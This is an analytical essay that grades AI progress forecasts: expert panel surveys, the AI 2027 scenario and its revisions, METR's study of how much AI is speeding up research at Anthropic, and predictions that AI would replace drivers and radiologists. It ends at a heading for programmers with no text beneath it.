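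Forecasters who gave high estimates also relied on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that his company, working with mathematicians, was twelve to eighteen months from settling one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which press reports later named as Navier–Stokes. Forecasters who gave low estimates mostly ignored this or dismissed it as corporate talk. A rival company produced the solution about two months after the end of his range. Hassabis had inside knowledge of a particular project, and that deserved more weight than most panellists gave it, though one near miss is a poor reason to trust company heads in general.

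### What the question will count as a solution

The panel's score on this question may differ considerably from how well it forecast the mathematics. The question resolves as yes only if the Clay Institute recognises the solution and five specialists agree that AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". The institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* shows how much these rules can affect a forecast. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel's research, noticed that recognition by the end of 2027 would need a solution published by the end of 2025, and gave it a 2% chance. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040,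 largely because of Hassabis's remark.

The 2027 question will therefore almost certainly resolve as no, although AI solved two of the problems in 2026. A forecast of 10% will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, and a forecast of 0% based on the belief that AI could never do creative mathematics will score even better. OpenAI's solution cannot be recognised before September 2028. The two-year wait for the Riemann hypothesis may not have started, because Alpöge released his proof as code, without a journal paper. Recognition may come by the end of 2030, but it took more than seven years for the Poincaré conjecture. If it comes by then, the experts' 20% will score 0.64 and Mayland's 40% will score 0.36.

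These rules also make the 20% harder to interpret. A panellist might have thought a solution by 2028 fairly likely and official recognition by 2030 much less likely. Some low forecasters cited the two-year rule. But the median for 2027 was 10%, which makes little sense if the experts knew the rule, so many of them were probably forecasting a solution rather than its recognition. As forecasts of a solution, their answers were much too pessimistic.

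### How views moved between 2025 and 2026

In the first wave the panel rated how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium such as agriculture. The institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level changed as follows:

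| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% raised their answer by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The changes are a little larger than they look because the scale is roughly logarithmic. If each level means ten times the impact, a rise of 0.20 levels is an increase in impact of about 60%.

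The spring survey also covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median forecast for the year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

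The experts' 2050 date for AGI leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century that AGI has arrived. Including it lowers the chance by 2050 from 50% to about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance reaches 50% in roughly 2057. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which also covers physical tasks. The panel gave a later date for what seems an easier target, after three more years of rapid progress.

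Whether such a small revision was reasonable depends partly on what the panellists knew. The survey closed on 11 May 2026, before the Millennium Prize results and before FrontierMath reached 94%, so they couldn't have considered either. The repeated question was also about social impact by 2040, and someone could be surprised by how well AI does mathematics and still expect companies and governments to adopt it slowly. AGI also requires AI to be good at nearly everything. In the Wave 2 survey, experts predicted that about half of the panel in 2030 would still see serious weaknesses in AI's ability to generalise and to detect gaps in its own knowledge, and high benchmark scores don't settle whether those weaknesses remain.

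The panel's answers about time horizons are harder to defend. Experts expected the 80% horizon to go from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. If it kept doubling at that rate, about every seven months, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. But they didn't give AI an even chance of 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more until 2030, which implies that progress would slow sharply almost as soon as 2026 ended. Superforecasters said 2028, close to what their own short-term forecast implied, and the public said 2037. The slight difference in wording between the two questions can hardly explain a gap of more than two years in the experts' answers. By then the institute had reported that experts were underestimating benchmark progress, on LiveCodeBench Pro and in its 2022 tournament. The experts had raised their forecasts, but probably by too little.

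Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than experts in the 2022 tournament. By spring 2026 they had moved about twice as far as experts on Silver's scale and expected both AGI and eight-hour tasks sooner. This may reflect their habit of revising often, though one wave is not enough to show that they now forecast AI better. The panel will know about the Riemann proof when it next answers the AGI question. If the median is still near 2050, the experts will need to explain why a result most of them thought unlikely this decade doesn't change the date.

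### The dispute over the scenario question

The first survey also described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. Under slow progress AI is a useful assistant, under moderate progress it is an effective collaborator, and under rapid progress it can match or surpass the best people in most fields. Respondents estimated what percentage of panellists would choose each description in December 2030. The experts' average estimates were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The institute first reported these figures as probabilities, saying that the average expert gave rapid progress a "23% chance".

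Readers objected within days that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a chance *r* that progress will be rapid. If it is, a share *a* of the panel will choose "rapid", and if it isn't, a share *b* will choose it anyway. The share the panellist should expect is

r × a + (1 − r) × b

This equals *r* only if the whole panel votes correctly, with *a* at 100% and *b* at zero. An answer of 23% could come from a panellist who gives rapid progress a 33% chance but expects a divided vote (*a* = 60%, *b* = 5%), or from one who gives it a 12% chance but expects more people to choose "rapid" whatever happens (*a* = 80%, *b* = 15%). A panellist who gave the most likely result of the vote instead of the average might have answered close to zero while thinking rapid progress quite possible.

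The institute accepted the criticism and changed the wording in both the report and its announcement of the panel. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record the change and credit a blogger called titotal with fully explaining the error. The AGI question also depends on panellists' future views, but it avoids this problem by asking for the chance that more than half of them will agree.

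Even with the correction, panellists who expected less than the slow-progress scenario in 2030 had no option to choose. The report summarised that scenario as a plateau near current levels, but the description panellists received included AI that handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots that load dishwashers in some homes.

Wave 5, which asked when AI would match superforecasters at forecasting, drew a similar complaint. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the institute's blog post made the superforecasters sound more "bullish" than the full report did. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer, since its business is human forecasting. In July 2026, five months after the post, the institute announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines*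 (de Neufville, 2026) explains that this means AI and superforecasters are statistically indistinguishable on the institute's own test.

The difference between a vote share and a probability matters for later waves, in which panelists forecast what would follow from each scenario. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if AI progress by 2030 is rapid and 85 if it is slow. To combine these into one forecast, a reader has to weight each scenario by its probability, and the 23% from the first survey can't be used as that weight because it is a vote share.

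## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which all the numbers have to fit together, unlike the panel's forecasts, which are separate answers to separate questions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. In 2021 he had written a similar story covering 2022 to 2026, which the AI Futures Project describes as having held up well. He had intended to carry it on to AGI, but in his introduction to *AI 2027* he admits that he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. His co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the group wrote the new story because they didn't think anyone had written a good scenario that followed events all the way through.

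### The story and the two models behind it

In the story, companies in mid-2025 advertise AI agents as personal assistants, but the agents are unreliable and few people use them. Meanwhile, more specialised agents are starting to change programming and research. A fictional company called OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months and trains models that are especially good at AI research. During 2027 its AI goes from fully automating coding to being superintelligent, or far better than the best people at almost everything.

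The scenario's dates came largely from two models. The timelines model starts from METR's time horizon for coding tasks and extends the trend until AI could replace software engineers. The takeoff model covers what happens next, as AI that can do research produces better AI sooner, and the better AI speeds up research further. AI 2027 expresses the speedup as a multiplier, so that at 3x, one month brings as much progress as three months would without AI.

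The year 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely, but many readers took it to be the authors' median, the year by which they thought AI had an even chance of reaching the forecast level. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, 10% to 2030 and the rest to later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2030. Scott Alexander, another co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing, and that the others had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", with about a 20% chance of events moving at least as quickly. A sceptic later argued in *My AI Predictions for 2027* that progress would take longer, and someone on the scenario's side replied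 that its authors all agreed. On its page *AI 2027*, FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the project, also gives very early dates a lower probability than the authors did.

### The curve in the timelines model

In June 2025 the forum writer titotal published a long review of the timelines model. The main target was the authors' assumption that the time horizon might grow faster than exponentially. In that version of the model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *D* months, then *n* doublings take

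D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10D × (1 − 0.9^n)

However large *n* becomes, the total never reaches 10*D*. With a first doubling of five months, the horizon becomes infinite within 50 months.

Titotal objected that a curve like this gives nearly the same answer whatever AI can do today. On this curve, an AI system that starts with a horizon of 15 minutes takes 13 doublings, or 37 months, to reach 2,000 hours, about a working year. Starting at 1.5 seconds instead adds about nine doublings but only eight months. On an ordinary exponential curve with five-month doublings, it would add 46 months. Titotal also thought that the authors had given too little evidence for the curve's shape, and that the curve fitted past data badly.

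The authors argued that if AI ever becomes able to do any task that people can do, however long, its horizon will have no upper limit, so growth must outrun an exponential at some point. This supports a curve that eventually bends upwards, but gives no reason to choose 10% over 3% or to start the bend in 2025. Lifland accepted several of titotal's corrections and changed the model, but still considered accelerating growth plausible.

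Titotal also found that a graph the authors had shared widely did not show their model's results. The AI Futures Project has acknowledged the error and conceded in its notes that even the curve it had meant to draw was not an actual run of the model. The group replaced the model in December 2025. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were themselves listing "huge weaknesses" in the time-horizon method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They wrote that nobody knows what horizon would be enough to automate coding, and that disagreement about the shape of the curve can lead to vastly different dates. They added two methods, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, though the same people chose the inputs to each.

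### Grading by pace

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Their measure is a *pace of progress* multiplier, which compares how long something was supposed to take, counting from publication, with how long it took:

pace = predicted time ÷ actual time

If the scenario has AI reaching some level six months after publication and AI actually takes nine months, the pace is 6/9, or about 0.67. A pace above 1 means events are moving faster than in the scenario.

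Overall, they estimated in February that progress on the measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%. The February figure depended on how they averaged. Grouping the predictions by category first gave 58% to 66%, the figures they preferred, while weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

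The overall score doesn't show how widely the items differ. In this table, the paces for the coding benchmark and the valuation are rough calculations from the dates.

| Item | In the scenario | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% by then; above 85% by April 2026 | about 0.25 |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | about 0.4 |
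| Speed-up of AI research by AI | Already noticeable in early 2025, then rising | By late 2025, about the level assumed for early 2025 | about 0.17 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slightly above 1 |
| 80% time horizon for coding | A central run of the April 2025 model | Slightly faster | 1.04 |

The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace the model predicted, but only 0.66 times the pace shown in the published graph, whose curve was drawn incorrectly. Anyone who relied on the graph therefore expected much faster progress than the model implied.

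The horizon has probably fallen behind the forecast since then. The forecast curve accelerates, so it is much harder to match in its second year than in its first. A reader comment under the AI Futures Project's article quotes the grading post as saying that the April 2025 model implied an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The actual 80% horizon is now probably about 12 hours, more than three doublings short of that.

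The research speed-up scored badly mainly because the starting figure was too high. AI 2027 was written before METR published its first experiment on whether AI makes programmers faster, and the result was lower than the scenario had assumed. Kokotajlo wrote in the comments that the speed-up had clearly grown during 2025 and that the low grade was "arguably" unfair. The blog Second Thoughts took the opposite view, putting the speed-up at only 17% of the prediction and arguing that the 65% average mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in practice. A reply under the post noted that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Revenue is evidence that customers find AI useful, but the scenario's rapid changes in 2027 depend on AI speeding up research, which was the weakest item in February.

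Many of the scenario's qualitative predictions held up. As predicted, AI agents that book trips and order food appeared in 2025 and struggled to find users. However, the race was closer than in the scenario, and the authors estimated the leading American company's advantage at zero to two months.

A pace of 65% is close to what Kokotajlo expected when he published. The story's rapid changes are centred on mid-2027, about 27 months after publication, but his median at the time was 2028, the middle of which was 39 months away. Progress that matched his median would therefore run at about 69% of the story's pace (27/39). The 65% figure is evidence against the story as a literal schedule, but hardly any evidence against his median.

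Lifland and Kokotajlo also used the pace to adjust their dates. The scenario's events for 2027 take place 21 to 33 months after its publication. At 65% of the scenario's speed, they would take place 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and they used their newer model to move the range later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

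### How the authors' dates moved

The group mostly forecasts when an *automated coder* will arrive. This is AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The table shows the authors' median dates.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
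| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

When AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo gave 2028 for the start of the rapid changes, a slightly different event, so his date moved later by a year or more during 2025. This was probably partly because of a lower estimate of how much AI was already helping researchers.

The dates then moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons. They now thought the time horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months instead of every five and a half, because METR had improved its test and measured new models. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. He based this change on how much one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him, whereas the new doubling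 times are based on measurements. Cutting the required horizon to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, which makes the date about six months earlier at one doubling every four months.

By August the authors preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them *u* times as fast, the method assumes that *u* − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that the speed-up was 2x in August, that *u* − 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to 20x. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The date depends heavily on the starting figure. METR's February 2026 study had found 1.04x to 1.2x, probably an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported 4x. With the same doubling time, starting at 1.2x would move the date to 2029,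 and starting at 4x would move it to the summer of 2027.

These medians also came with wide ranges. Lifland gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. With a range that wide, moving the median by two years changes the forecast less than it might seem.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Less than three months later the authors changed their forecasts again, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on AI. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main figures.

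Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Its public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4.

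METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training.

Outsiders can't check the guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. The redactions covered important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic offered one member of METR's team a job during the period. That person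 declined, and METR had a colleague review their work.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* five days after METR's report. They calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly the result of crediting AI with 80% of a doubling (2^0.8 is 1.74). In the scenario, AI doesn't reach that speed-up until about five months later. Being five months ahead after 19 months means moving at about 1.26 times the scenario's pace. The research speed-up had therefore gone from the scenario's worst item to one of its best in nine months, although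 the two grades rest on different measurements.

All the authors now expected a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

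### Good updating or overreaction

In the August version of the model, a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November had a probability of under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings. When a forecaster observes something that unlikely, either the model or the observation is wrong. If the 4% was reasonable, and METR's findings were ten times as likely if the true speed-up was at least 1.7x than if it was lower, the probability should rise to 29%. To reach 50%, the findings would have to be 24 times as likely. The evidence is hardly that strong, since it is an estimate that might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, multiplied by a guess about AI's share.

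The forecasters mostly concluded that their model was wrong, but they looked for the fault and found no firm answer. One method keeps only the model runs in which the speed-up is 1.7x in November, which gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. This method treats METR's guess as a measurement. If the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2x in May, the date is later. Their simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028, but most of these start from the same few figures about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears.

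Other evidence also pointed to a large speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x six weeks earlier, and he was surprised that so many forecasters hadn't expected one that large. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies this question closely, had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. On this view, part of the November revision was a correction that forecasters should have made months before.

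The main dispute is about how much faster AI would have to make researchers to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra calculates the required speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities depend on better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the gain in researchers' speed has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Because easy ideas run out sooner when progress is faster, she puts the required speedup today at about ten times. Anthropic's staff reported 12x in informal polls.

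Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds these figures too high to believe. He largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but then worked out that if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the latest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2, which Tadepalli converts to a speed-up of about 1.3x. This understates the total benefit of AI because the comparison is with an older model rather than with no AI, but it is still far below 12x. People who say that AI makes them 12 times as fast may be thinking of the times when it helped them most.

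Tadepalli's other explanation is that Anthropic gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more compute as they become more productive. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he estimates that accounting for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

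A rival account attributes even less of the acceleration to AI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training in step-by-step reasoning. Nobody attributed that speedup to AI agents, because they weren't good enough then. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so their acceleration may be the same one-off gain a year later. This fits the lower figure of 1.4 that METR found when it included all developers. METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but that progress is still fast now mostly because of AI. Its reasons for the second claim are redacted.

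If AI is causing the acceleration, better AI should make progress faster still. If a new training method or a burst of extra computing power caused it, the faster pace may continue, but there is less reason to expect it to keep increasing.

Several people who take METR's findings seriously stopped short of the authors' conclusion. Davidson, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), calls the report strong evidence for earlier automation of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate to superintelligence. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are treating the fastest outcome as the expected one. Tadepalli adds that AI could become excellent at AI research and still lack the data to match experts in other fields, a step on which METR's study offers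 no evidence.

Forecasters can reasonably revise often, but if they have taken all the evidence into account, they shouldn't be able to guess the direction of their next revision. In 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times in a row. Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four, so this is only a hint that the group was updating too slowly in April and August. The November move looks right in direction, but its size is harder to defend because it depends on AI's share of the acceleration. The figures that would settle that share, including the growth in Anthropic's computing power for experiments, are not public.

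## Predictions that AI would soon replace drivers, radiologists and programmers

Kokotajlo and his co-authors tried to predict when AI could do the work of one company's programmers and researchers. For more than a decade, prominent people have made predictions about whole occupations, usually in a sentence or two on a stage or an earnings call. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, has made many about driving. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made one about radiology, the reading of medical scans, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made one about programming.

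A prediction that AI will replace an occupation involves three claims: that a machine will be able to do the work, that regulators, employers and customers will let it, and that fewer people will have the job as a result. For drivers, radiologists and programmers, the machines have become much more capable, though mostly later than promised, and employment has changed far less than the predictions led people to expect.

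### Drivers

In September 2013 Musk thought Tesla's cars should be able to drive 90% of miles by themselves within three years. By December 2015 he expected "complete autonomy in approximately two years", and he has made at least one new dated promise every year since. These are some of them:

| Date | What Musk promised | Deadline | What was true at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | December 2017 | Drivers had to supervise every Tesla |
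| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla had not made the drive |
| April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis | End of 2020 | There were none |
| April 2025 | "Millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously" | Second half of 2026 | Texas, Tesla's main market, had 1,958 registered on 4 December |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population | End of 2025 | Tesla served part of Austin, with safety monitors |
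| July 2025 | Owners can add their own cars to the fleet | End of 2026 | Tesla now promises this for 2027 |

Musk's best-known promise about driverless cars came in 2019, when he told investors that in the following year "we will have over a million robo taxis on the road". Owners would add their cars to a ride-hailing app, and Tesla would keep 25 to 30% of the revenue, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*.

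Musk has often said that his dates depend on regulators. In 2019, according to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*, he predicted that Tesla would make cars it considered autonomous by the second quarter of 2020 and would then have to convince the authorities. The technical part of that forecast failed, and slow regulators can't explain why. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Tesla didn't carry passengers without a safety monitor in the car until January 2026, in Austin.

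Musk has done better with small promises only months away. In January 2025 he said that Tesla would launch a paid, unsupervised service in Austin in June. The service started in June, but with a person monitoring it from the front passenger seat. In January 2026 he said production of the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel, would start in April, and it did, though very slowly. But he has missed short deadlines too. In February 2018 he thought a coast-to-coast drive was three to six months away, and Tesla didn't make one that year.

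Tesla keeps postponing its larger promises. In July 2025 Musk told investors that owners would be able to add their cars to the robotaxi fleet "confidently next year" (Fortune, 2025). On its October 2026 earnings call, Tesla promised that customers' cars would drive unsupervised in 2027, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*. On the same call, Tesla skipped a popular shareholder question about upgrades for cars with an older computer. It had been telling buyers since 2016 that its new cars contained all the hardware they needed to drive themselves.

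Musk also said on an earlier call that he expected robotaxis to "move the financial needle" for Tesla by the second half of 2026, Fortune reported. By October, Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 3.3 million miles unsupervised. Even at $3 a mile, the top of the range Musk once gave for ordinary ride-hailing, that comes to about $10 million, or 0.01% of Tesla's yearly revenue of around $100 billion.

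In the areas where Waymo operates, a machine can do the main part of a taxi driver's work. The company said in October 2026 that it was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week. In February it was providing more than 400,000 a week in six metropolitan areas, and it now operates in 15 American cities (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In California it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, according to state data (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

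Waymo's cars still need some help from remote staff, who assisted those in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, about four times per 100 rides or once every 200 miles. The company also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months this year. Hubbard found that 47.9% of the cars' miles had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter, probably in part because Waymo added cars faster than it gained customers. Musk also promised more than Waymo has done, since he was describing privately owned cars that would go anywhere in the country.

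Getting regulatory permission for driverless cars is less of an obstacle than it was. In August California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties, and Tesla now runs cars without safety monitors in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida. In the San Francisco Bay Area, however, Tesla still has a driver in every car, and Electrek points out that it couldn't legally operate there without one.

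To replace many drivers, robotaxis also have to be cheaper than cars with drivers, and nobody has shown yet that they are. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost about $5.50 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so investors are still paying for much of the service. The loss isn't a measure of what it costs to run a robotaxi, because it includes the division's other businesses and Waymo's heavy spending on expansion.

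So far the effect on employment is small. If a full-time driver completes two trips an hour, or 80 a week, Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides are the work of about 6,000 drivers, while millions of people in the United States earn money from Uber and Lyft. The effect may already be measurable in cities with many robotaxis. Gridwise, a company that tracks drivers' earnings, analyzed five metropolitan areas with robotaxis and found that drivers there completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour in the fourth quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, compared with a fall of 2.6% nationally, Quartz reports. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived.

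The difference of 2.7 percentage points could have many causes, and Gridwise warns in *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* that its method can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in the same markets. Gridwise also found that bonus pay per trip rose by 186% over two years in cities with robotaxis, compared with 41% nationwide, perhaps because Uber and Lyft are competing harder to keep drivers in those cities. A study led by engineers at George Washington University suggests that robotaxis may not replace all ride-hailing drivers soon. Leah Kaplan, who worked on the study, says in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) that people forget what drivers provide besides driving.

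### Radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning (training large neural networks on examples) would do better than radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that logs prominent predictions, grades this one a miss, using 2021 as the deadline. People who quote Hinton often leave out his next remark, that it might take ten years, which would move the deadline to 2026.

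The website bases its grade on employment. The number of American radiologists rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and hospitals still can't find enough of them. The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, which studies the profession, projects that the supply will grow by another 26% by 2055 and that the shortage will continue. In 2025, Deena Mousa wrote in *Works in Progress* that radiologists' average income was about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. American consumer prices rose by more than a third in that time, so the real increase was perhaps a tenth.

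By those figures, AI had not displaced radiologists, but Hinton's forecast was about how well machines would do the work, and on that he was closer to being right. In January 2020, researchers at Google reported in *Nature* that their system had outperformed six radiologists at finding breast cancer in stored mammograms. The study covered one kind of scan and one disease, and the radiologists were working under test conditions. A program that does better on old images may do worse in a hospital with different machines and patients. By 2021, AI could match specialists on some narrow tasks, but no system could read the full range of scans that a radiologist sees.

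The best evidence from real screening comes from a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the full results. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program first scored each one for risk. Low-risk mammograms went to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and the program marked suspicious areas for them. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. Women in the AI group had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results showed that AI also cut the number of readings by 44%.

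This is a strong result for AI because it comes from a large trial in ordinary clinics rather than from stored images. It does not directly test Hinton's claim, because a radiologist looked at every mammogram in both groups. The trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, and did not measure how the program would have done alone. The clinics also did the screening in 2021 and 2022, and today's software may be considerably better.

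Trust in AI and permission to use it have changed more slowly than the software. Even in a trial designed to save work, the doctors kept a person in charge of every decision. A missed cancer can kill someone, and hospitals and insurers want to know who is responsible if that happens. This caution probably keeps AI from being used on its own for years after it becomes good enough.

A 44% cut in the work of reading screening mammograms need not eliminate jobs, because that reading is only one part of radiology. Radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, perform biopsies and discuss findings with other doctors. Because staff are short, they use the hours saved to work through the backlog.

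Hinton has partly withdrawn the prediction. In May 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a reasonable reading of his sentence about deep learning, but it doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists. That advice makes sense only if reading images is nearly all of the job, or if machines will soon do the rest too.

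Following the advice would also have done harm, even if AI eventually replaces radiologists. An American doctor spends about five years training as a radiologist after medical school. If hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have run out in about 2021, during a shortage and well before any machine could take over their work.

### Programmers

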